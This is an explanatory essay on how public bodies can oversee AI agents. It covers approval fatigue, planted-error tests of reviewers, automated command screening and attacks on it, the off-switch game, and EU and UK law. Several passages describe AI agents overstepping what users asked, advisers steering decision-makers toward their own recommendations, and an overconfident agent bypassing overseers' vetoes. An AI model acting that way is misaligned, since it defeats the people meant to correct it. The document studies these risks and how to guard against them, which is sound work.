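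Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had often run the code on ordinary examples that could not have exposed the fault. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that overseers need skill at the underlying work more than familiarity with the tool.

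A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed an agent's assumptions and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used it to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy barely changed (77% against 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. In an earlier study by the same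 team, people often justified accepting wrong answers on the grounds that the agent's process looked reasonable.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents pause for human approval before each risky step. People who receive dozens of these requests tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

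In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (14%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check that used a model to screen each command blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

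Anthropic had a commercial interest in a product that interrupts users less. The testers also had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Professionals guarding a real database would probably catch more of the dangerous commands, but even if they caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

People without a software background did better in an easier test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the seven. When a model approved safe actions and asked people about the rest, they blocked 54%, even though the model had referred all seven to them.

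A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never spend money" or "ask before deleting", and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some approvals were reasonable, since the seven actions included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But more than a third of the people who reviewed each action separately let the agent read private messages unrelated to the task.

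Some users skip approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

Asking a reviewer more often can therefore make an agent less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions. If a filter sends the reviewer a few dozen requests, including eight of the ten, the reviewer stays fresh enough to stop 17% of the eight, or 1.4 on average. If the filter sends hundreds of requests, including all ten, the reviewer might stop 5%, or 0.5 on average.

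### The irony of automation

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation in factories and cockpits. Designers automate the work people do least reliably, then ask them to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The better the machine is, the less practice operators get, and the failures left for them are rare and difficult. A very reliable system may therefore need more operator training than a poor one.

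The best direct evidence that using AI can erode skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers compared procedures done without AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648.

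A fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) would matter a great deal to patients if the AI caused it. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so differences in the patients or the season could have caused some of the fall. Three months is also too short to tell whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear with practice. The review found no other study that measured loss of skill directly.

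Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because watching an agent work gives people less practice at the task and less reason to think critically, so they become worse at noticing when the agent goes wrong. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gives some reason for concern, since software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests out of habit or time pressure, and such approvals may not show that they trusted the agent.

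The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Those studies support the claim that people often oversee AI badly, and give early signs that using AI can weaken some skills. But the colonoscopy study looked at doctors using a detection aid, and another study the paper cites measured brain activity while people wrote essays. Neither followed people overseeing agents over months to see whether they got worse at it. The long-term decline and the feedback loop are plausible inferences, and researchers could test both by planting the same errors at intervals in the work overseers check.

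The paper answers three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions they have to authorise as it goes. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. That could be a sensible way to divide their attention if they interrupt at the right moments.

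Another objection is that better tools and explanations will fix the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree but think that explanations can also make people trust an agent too much, as happened with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface. The third objection is that well-aligned agents will not need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that training on careless approvals could make agents worse. Their reply is fair for judgements about goals and values but weaker for spotting dangerous commands, where an automated check has already done far better than people.

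### Designing review work

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies, but the evidence for them is uneven. The best-tested is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that this and similar techniques reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, although participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. An official can easily decide on a claimant's case before reading the agent's recommendation. Nobody can draw up a bus timetable for a whole city to compare with the agent's, but officials could write down beforehand what would make them reject one, such as a 50-minute ride for a six-year-old.

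Pausing the agent only at consequential steps saves people's attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic's users refused 3% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that much of their oversight takes place before the agent starts, when they set limits and agree on a plan with it. Someone still has to identify the consequential steps, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look minor.

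An organisation can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting errors for them to find. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. Anthropic's experiment also used planted errors, and without them the 97% approval rate could have been mistaken for evidence that the agent behaved well. The tests need many planted errors, because an overseer who catches 40% of errors in the long run could easily catch anywhere from 4 to 12 out of 20. Judging a whole team's process is therefore safer than ranking individuals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers may also learn to look for the planted kind of error and overlook other kinds.

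Breaks and rotation should help with fatigue, but even fresh reviewers would probably miss most dangerous commands. In Anthropic's figures, testers caught only about 17% of them early in a session. Given the Polish study's findings, regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution against loss of skill. But the study did not test whether practice prevents that loss, and an employer has to accept slower work while people practise.

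In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed. Some of the gain may have come from practice rather than feedback. Feedback is easy to provide when a test soon reveals the error, but an official who wrongly stops a payment may never hear what happened to the claimant.

Checking a random sample thoroughly is often better than approving everything quickly. If 2% of an agent's decisions contain an error, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but the reviewer must also recognise it. Someone who catches 39% of errors, like the programmers above, has only a 70% chance of finding any in 150 decisions and would need to check about 380 to get back to 95%. Sampling works well for a fault that affects many cases, such as income averaging, but badly for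 a single disaster. If one decision in 2,700 is catastrophic, a sample of 150 will not include it about 94% of the time. Even when it does, the audit may come too late to prevent the harm.

Organisations can also direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. Identifying doubtful cases well could therefore save reviewers more time than slightly improving the agent.

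AI can help reviewers by screening actions, pointing out doubtful steps or, as in debate, arguing against another system's answer. Anthropic's automated check is the most impressive example so far, but when the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with disguised commands, it missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves. In Yan's study, people approved 46% of the unrequested actions that a model had correctly referred to them. An automatic block is a much stronger safeguard than a warning to a tired reviewer, but it also hands the decision to the AI. That is acceptable when the decision is about deleting a database, but much less so when it is about refusing someone a benefit.

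### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it.

When an official approves hundreds of an agent's decisions a day, the record shows the official's name beside each approval, so a wrongly stopped payment looks like the official's mistake. The agency can discipline or retrain the official and carry on with the same agent and workload. This is unfair to the official and leaves the cause in place. Green argues that human oversight policies encourage this by letting agencies and the companies that sell algorithms avoid accountability for the harm they do.

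Making a named person responsible can still help, because people tend to take more care over decisions they will have to defend. But that person needs time to investigate and the power to refuse. An agency can check how often its overseers have refused, how often they were right, and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody has refused in a year, either the agent is excellent or the overseers are not really deciding. Planting a few errors would help the agency find out which is true.

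Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. An agency that wanted one official to approve 2,700 decisions a day would have to test whether officials with that workload catch mistakes. Judging by the experiments with coding agents, the officials would probably fail that test.

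## Deciding which decisions people must keep

People can properly review only a small share of what agents do, so a public body has to choose which work they should review. It also has to decide whether people should keep some decisions no matter how well agents perform. Both choices are easier if it first asks whether the task needs an agent.

### Adviser or agent

An AI adviser answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a comparison by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A mapping program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can reject. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the top-scoring action. Since only the last step differs, an organisation can often have the AI do the calculation and leave the action to people.

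Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even AI far more capable than people could work this way. In his account, people would use many AI services, each with a limited task, and only some of them would be agents. In medical research, for example, some systems could design experiments while others described what each proposal would mean for patients. Scientists, regulators and patients would still choose among the proposals.

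*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter kind of adviser called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people. It could assist with scientific research, help researchers build safer AI, or act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the estimated chance of harm is too high.

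A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. A published election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system make predictions about an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. Their paper is a research plan and presents no working system. LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, is trying to build one, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has since produced a formal safety case, a structured argument that the guardrail would be safe. People would still have to decide which harms count and how much risk to accept, even if the guardrail worked perfectly.

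The main objection is that agents will outcompete advisers. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons. The first is that people slow decisions down. If a person takes up half the time a trading program needs to reach a decision, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. The second is that people may make the results worse. In chess contests that allowed players to consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

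The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to examine, run experiments and use other software, while an adviser has to work with what people give it. An agent can also decline to act, so in theory it should never do worse than an adviser.

Leading companies evidently find these advantages attractive, since they have concentrated on building general-purpose agents. The advantages matter less for many public decisions. If a council's final vote takes two weeks of a year-long bus redesign, dropping the vote would shorten the project by only about 4%. An agent can also run simulations and search records without the power to change a real timetable. Drexler considers the argument that competition will force people to give up strategic control "surprisingly weak". Machines could handle responses that have to be fast, while people take their time choosing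 among good options that AI has prepared.

That division works only where the fast responses don't commit people to a strategy. It also assumes that people use the time they have. A navigation app only gives advice, but drivers who follow its every instruction can change a city's traffic as much as an agent would.

### Four stages of a decision

A public body can also delegate part of a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the choosing stage, for example, a system might list every option, recommend one, act unless a person objects in time, or act without telling anyone.

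A benefits agency could divide up the case of the claimant who reported a wage late because of a hospital stay as follows:

| Stage | Work in this case | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Find the payslips, tax records and hospital letter | Agent, with the claimant free to add documents |
| Analysing | Calculate what the claimant earned each fortnight and how late the report was | Agent, with a program checking the arithmetic |
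| Choosing | Decide whether the hospital stay excuses the delay | Official |
| Acting | Continue or stop the payment and write to the claimant | Software, once the official has decided |

In this arrangement, the third stage is not automated and the last is almost fully automatic, so asking how autonomous the whole system is would not get a useful answer. Robodebt could run through all four stages without an official looking at the case.

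The early stages can still determine the choice. An official who never sees the hospital letter will probably stop the payment. If an agent reduces 400 possible bus plans to three, it has made most of the decision before the council meets. A summary may also leave out a plan's main drawback or describe the plan in the most attractive way. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with pointing out this danger.

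If developers reward the adviser whenever passenger numbers rise, it does better by talking the council into the plan it recommends. Drexler suggests optimising advice for what would happen if the client took each action, but not for whether the client takes it. A council could reward accurate forecasts for whichever plan it picks. This would remove most of the adviser's incentive to persuade, though it could still score well by steering the council towards plans that are easy to predict, such as changing nothing. Drexler also accepts that competition may favour advisers whose messages appeal to clients for bad reasons.

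### Eleven characteristics of a task

Which stages to delegate depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics to consider before handing one over. For the benefits agency, they become these questions:

| Characteristic | Question |
|---|---|
| Complexity | How many steps does a case take, and how difficult is the reasoning? |
| Criticality | How much harm does a wrong decision do? |
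| Uncertainty | How unclear are the facts, or the chances of success? |
| Duration | How long will the agent have to work? |
| Cost | How much will the computing cost? |
| Resource requirements | Which tools, data, permissions and human skills does the work need? |
| Constraints | Which legal, ethical and practical limits apply? |
| Verifiability | How easily can someone check the result? |
| Reversibility | How far can the agency undo the effects? |
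| Contextuality | How much background and sensitive information does the agent need? |
| Subjectivity | How far does success depend on preferences instead of facts? |

Criticality, verifiability, reversibility and subjectivity should weigh most in public decisions because they concern how badly people suffer when the agent is wrong, whether anyone notices, whether the agency can put things right, and whether people agree on what "wrong" means. Claimants also can't go to a rival benefits office, as a dissatisfied customer might go to another company. Complexity, duration and cost mainly affect how difficult or expensive the work is, and a better agent or a larger budget can help with those.

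Two other characteristics can override these four. If the law requires an official to make a decision, it must stay with that official. A task that needs everyone's medical records may be unsuitable for an agent because of what a leak would expose, even if the agent makes excellent decisions.

Here is how the four might apply to some public tasks, with rough ratings:

| Task | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility | Subjectivity | Reasonable arrangement |
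|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting consultation replies by theme | Low | High, by sampling | High | Low | Agent sorts, people check a sample |
| Blocking commands that could delete a database | High | Fairly high | High, since people can lift a block | Low | Software blocks at once, people hear appeals |
| Deciding whether to excuse a late report | High for the claimant | Low | Partial | High | Agent prepares the file, official decides |
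| Closing a hospital | Very high | Low | Very low | High | Agent compares options, elected body decides |

Averaging the four ratings would be a mistake, because reliable checking can make up for high stakes but not for subjectivity. An agent could calculate the loads on a bridge if engineers and independent software verified the result, but no test can establish that a hospital stay is a good enough excuse. Tomašev and colleagues think that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what is valuable and give repeated feedback.

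The ratings apply to individual decisions, and one job may involve several decisions. Moving a bus stop by twenty metres is easy to undo, while moving it to the far side of a busy road may put the only accessible stop out of reach for someone who uses a wheelchair. An agency that rated "bus planning" as a whole would miss this difference.

### When review pays

For decisions that an agent makes, the agency still has to decide whether a person should check each one. Let p be the agent's error rate, d the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and L the loss from each error. Let f be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, M the loss from each of those, and c the cost of a review. Review pays when

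p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M.

The left side is the loss that review prevents in an average case. The right side is the reviewer's time plus the harm done by overturning good decisions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent errs in 2% of cases, and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors but wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions. Each mistake by the agent or the reviewer costs $5,000, and each review costs $15. Review then prevents an average of $60 of loss per case but costs $64, made up of the $15 review and about $49 in wrongly overturned decisions, so it isn't quite worth doing. If each agent error costs $50,000 and nothing else changes, review prevents $600 of loss for the same $64. Review breaks even when an agent error costs about $5,300.

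Reviewing only some cases can be better than reviewing all or none. Suppose the losses are still $5,000 and the agency can identify a doubtful tenth of cases, in which the agent errs 12% of the time. The error rate in the rest is then about 0.9%. On average, reviewing a doubtful case gains about $300, while reviewing any other case loses about $38. The agency should therefore review the doubtful tenth and only samples of the rest.

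The catch rate d also depends on how many cases the reviewer gets. Tomašev and colleagues compare this with a manager's span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They expect critical tasks to need closer and more expensive oversight, which may make a human worker cheaper than a monitored agent.

Choosing a figure for L is partly a moral judgement. If an agency counts only its own money, wrongly stopping a payment may cost it nothing, and review will never seem worthwhile. A claimant who loses their home would put the loss much higher. An agent can apply the rule once people have decided whose losses count, but it shouldn't choose the figure.

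The rule also needs a reliable value for p. If an agent made four errors in a trial of 200 cases, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be between 0.5% and 5%. With the original numbers, review would lose about $50 per case at the lower rate and gain about $88 at the higher one. The rate can change after the trial, for instance when the agency updates the model or a recession brings in different kinds of claimant.

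The rule also doesn't account for errors that may occur together. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month. An independent 2% error rate would produce about 200 errors nearly every month. A 2% chance each month of a fault that makes every decision wrong would produce the same average, but with no errors in most months and 10,000 in a bad one. Under the rule, people would not review decisions in either situation. In the second, checking ten decisions in a bad month would almost certainly reveal the fault if the reviewer can recognise it.

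Catastrophic losses are the hardest case. Suppose a decision could do $10 billion of damage, and experts put the chance of error somewhere between one in a million and one in ten thousand. The expected loss is then between $10,000 and $1 million per decision. Review is clearly worth the money, but a reviewer who catches 60% of errors still leaves an expected loss of up to $400,000. The agency would do better to ask whether anyone, human or machine, should be able to take that action alone. Expected loss is also a poor guide when nobody could recover from the loss, because there would be no later decisions to balance it out.

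Bengio and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to such cases. When a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown, people should assess the risk carefully before taking it, and avoid experiments that could end in catastrophe. But refusing to use AI can also be dangerous, for example if it would have detected an epidemic weeks earlier. The principle is a clearer guide on whether to let an agent act than on whether to let it warn people, since people can check a warning before they respond.

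### The off-switch game

The review rule concerns oversight from the agency's side. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when an agent would have a reason to accept a person's veto. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

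Suppose an agent is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits for the person to decide, and the person always knows which case it is, they will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

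People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate e in both cases, waiting is worth

0.7(1 − e) × 10 − 0.3e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

This falls below 1, the value of acting at once, when e is above about 0.46. Below that threshold, even a fairly unreliable person is worth consulting, as long as asking itself has no downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the goal is clear and the toddler can't judge the driving.

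They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. Such a person might veto the good action 12% of the time but allow the bad one only 2% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 6, nearly as much as with someone who never errs. The testers in Anthropic's experiment erred mostly when much was at stake, allowing 86% of the dangerous commands. With someone like that, waiting is worth at most 1.8, so a small drawback to asking would cancel out the benefit.

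The agent's confidence matters as much as the person's skill. In the example, if the agent thinks the action is 99% likely to be good, waiting for the person is no longer worthwhile once the person errs more than about 2% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same problem, in which an agent that is too sure what people want, and knows they are irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off. An overconfident agent would therefore bypass overseers who could have corrected it, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The game gives designers a good reason to build agents that are uncertain about their goals, but it doesn't justify a public body letting an agent calculate for itself whether to obey a veto.

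Learning-to-defer algorithms make a similar comparison for each case. Developers train them on past cases that have both a known correct answer and a human expert's answer. The algorithm learns to hand a case to the expert when the expert is likely to do better by enough to justify asking. It can therefore keep a case that it often gets wrong, if experts get such cases wrong more often. The method suits questions such as whether a scan shows a tumour, because doctors eventually learn the answer. It can't learn when to hand over the question of the late report, because the records show what officials decided but not whether they were right.

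### Fixed limits and earned autonomy

All of these methods let the boundary move as agents improve, but some people want parts of it fixed. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of AI system. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits developers set in advance, and people no longer control what it can do.

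Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing an AI system's autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much help the system can give. But they conclude that risks to people also grow, and they see no clear benefit that requires the highest level of autonomy. They think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks. In response to the argument that highly autonomous AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change, they say that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

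This position draws on existing literature and product descriptions, and does not measure how much harm each level does. For a public body, the levels also leave out what the agent controls. An agent that writes and runs its own code on a sealed computer may be harmless, while a much simpler program that can stop a million payments is not. Limiting which decisions an agent may make would protect claimants better than limiting how it works.

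The consensus document from a May 2026 AI safety meeting in Singapore takes a more gradual approach. Its companion report on agents says that people should decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. As an agent proves reliable, an organisation can require fewer approvals. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by users.

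Earned autonomy fits the review rule well, since a lower error rate makes review less worthwhile. But earning it can take a long record. To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than once in 100 decisions, an agency needs about 300 decisions in a row without an error. To be as confident that it errs less than once in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000, and somebody must establish the right answer for each decision. A benefits agency handles enough cases to do this for factual questions, but a council that redesigns its bus network every ten years does not. A new model may also behave differently from the old one, which makes the old record less useful.

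Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for a fixed limit, because nobody can test an agent on real decisions to use them and a single mistake could kill millions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of these decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A simple rule also helps diplomacy, because a rival can understand it more easily than a promise to use AI only when it is reliable enough.

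These are political commitments, which other countries can't easily verify. They also apply mainly to the decision itself, so AI could still be used in the warning systems that inform it. Mitchell and colleagues recall that in 1980 American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Human control worked because they had other evidence to consult. A president with five minutes and a single AI-written assessment would formally have the same control but be much less able to use it.

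### Legitimacy

Even if a model could predict the winner of every election with 99.9% accuracy, at a thousandth of the cost of holding one, cancelling elections would be wrong. An election shows whom voters prefer, but it also gives the winner the right to govern, which a prediction can't do. Similarly, a surgeon who knows exactly what a patient would choose still has to ask for consent. Drexler describes human oversight of medical research, which ethics and law require, as "part of the task", so a system that removed it would be doing a different job.

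The review rule leaves this out because it counts only the losses from wrong decisions. If a council and an agent would both close the same hospital, then under the rule it doesn't matter which of them decides. It might matter a lot to residents who opposed the closure. They had a vote on the councillors and could argue with them beforehand, which gives them some reason to accept a council decision they dislike. And when people disagree about what matters, the claim that an agent's choice has lower expected losses depends on somebody's view of what counts as a loss.

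A defender of delegation could answer that this respect for procedure leads to avoidable deaths. If an agent's plan for hospital closures would save ten more people a year than the council's, choosing the council's plan would mean those ten people die to preserve everyone else's right to decide. I take this objection seriously. A council can address it by having the agent publish its plan and forecasts before the vote, and by requiring councillors who reject the plan to explain why. This keeps the decision with the council while making good advice harder to ignore.

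A decision can also be legitimate when no elected person makes it. Unelected officials decide most benefit claims, and many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates. A parliament could likewise authorise an agent to adjust bus frequencies within published limits. Whoever delegates the decision must have the authority to do so, and must do it knowingly and in public. Even with a parliament's approval, it is harder to justify delegating decisions about who holds power. If agents drew electoral boundaries or extended their own authority, voters could lose the means to reverse the arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues observe that fully autonomous agents would have to be trusted with moral decisions, and that people may never choose to allow this.

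An agency can find out which kind of reason it has for keeping a decision by asking whether it would hand the decision to an agent that made half as many mistakes. If so, people should keep the decision only until such an agent exists, and the agency should continue testing. If not, better test results are no reason to hand it over. Officials may also refuse in order to protect their own positions, so they should have to say what claimants or voters would lose if an agent decided instead.

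## Accountability and the ability to take decisions back

When a claimant's payment stops, the claimant should be able to find out who decided, why, and how to get the decision changed, even if an agent did most of the work. The agency has to arrange this before the agent starts.

An agency that uses an AI agent to decide claims needs a law that lets it make those decisions and use software to do so. It also needs a named official who answers for the agent and has the authority to switch it off. The agency must keep records of each case, including the documents the agent read, its instructions, the version of the model and every action it took. Claimants need reasons they can dispute, and an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Finally, the agency needs a working way to stop the agent and repair what it has already done.

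These arrangements depend on one another. An appeal is of little use without the reasons for the decision, and an agency with poor records can't work out whom to repay.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out. The rule covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or a similar control. A benefits agent would almost certainly fall under this rule, while an agent that draws up bus timetables probably would not.

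Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits agent that enters service in December 2026 could therefore run for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applies to it.

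Data protection law already restricts some of these decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a parliament can still allow an AI agent to decide benefits claims. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change by March 2026.

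Britain has gone further towards allowing automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. Ramsay's *UK data reform becomes reality* notes that stricter rules still apply to sensitive information such as health data. Those rules would cover an agent that decided whether a hospital stay excused a late report, because a hospital letter is health data.

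Under the British law, a decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An official who approved 2,700 decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than 11 seconds for each, and it would be hard to call that involvement meaningful. An agency that relied on such approvals might be making automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires.

### Why a stop button may not be enough

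Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes a degree of control over agents that is difficult to achieve. An emergency shutdown needs a trigger, and designers can't specify triggers for situations they haven't foreseen. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions there is none. In one of their examples, an AI agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Switching the agent off would have prevented further losses but would not have recovered the PlayStation.

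They also find a gap in the duties the Act assigns. The company providing a high-risk system must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisation using it. That organisation must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend it when serious risks arise, but the Act does not clearly require it to carry out the specified measures. The provider may not get enough information from the company that built the underlying model to explain the agent's behaviour. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before using certain high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these assessments happen once or at intervals, while an agent's behaviour may change after an assessment.

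This argument is a legal analysis and does not test how often stop buttons fail. It is strongest for agents that work across many systems. A benefits agency can make its agent much easier to stop by limiting what the agent can do and delaying the effects of its decisions. Suppose an agent orders an end to 500 people's payments each day, and the agency takes ten days to notice a fault. If the orders take effect at once, up to 5,000 people will have lost money by then. If each order takes effect after 14 days, the agency can cancel all 5,000 in time. The delay means paying some people for two weeks when they are not entitled to it, which may be a reasonable cost.

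The agency also has to decide in advance what happens when someone presses the button. For benefits, the safe default is usually to keep paying. Ambulance dispatch has no safe default, because stopping the agent could leave people waiting for help. Another dispatcher therefore has to be ready to take over.

### Early public-sector practice

Governments are still working out rules for their own AI agents. In September 2026 a working group of officials at the OECD wrote that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy. The group has so far set out questions but no rules. Its members work under different legal systems and do not expect agents to develop the same way in every country.

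The Urban Institute, a research organisation, has published a more practical guide for American state and local agencies. In *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, Cressman (2026) asks them to define an agent's purpose and measure its success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and keep an accessible audit trail. The guide is for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits, and does not cover agencies that only buy a general chatbot for their staff. Cressman accepts that smaller teams may not be able to do everything and asks them to record what they left out and why. That is sensible for a prototype, but an agency should not give an agent power over payments until claimants have a working way to appeal.

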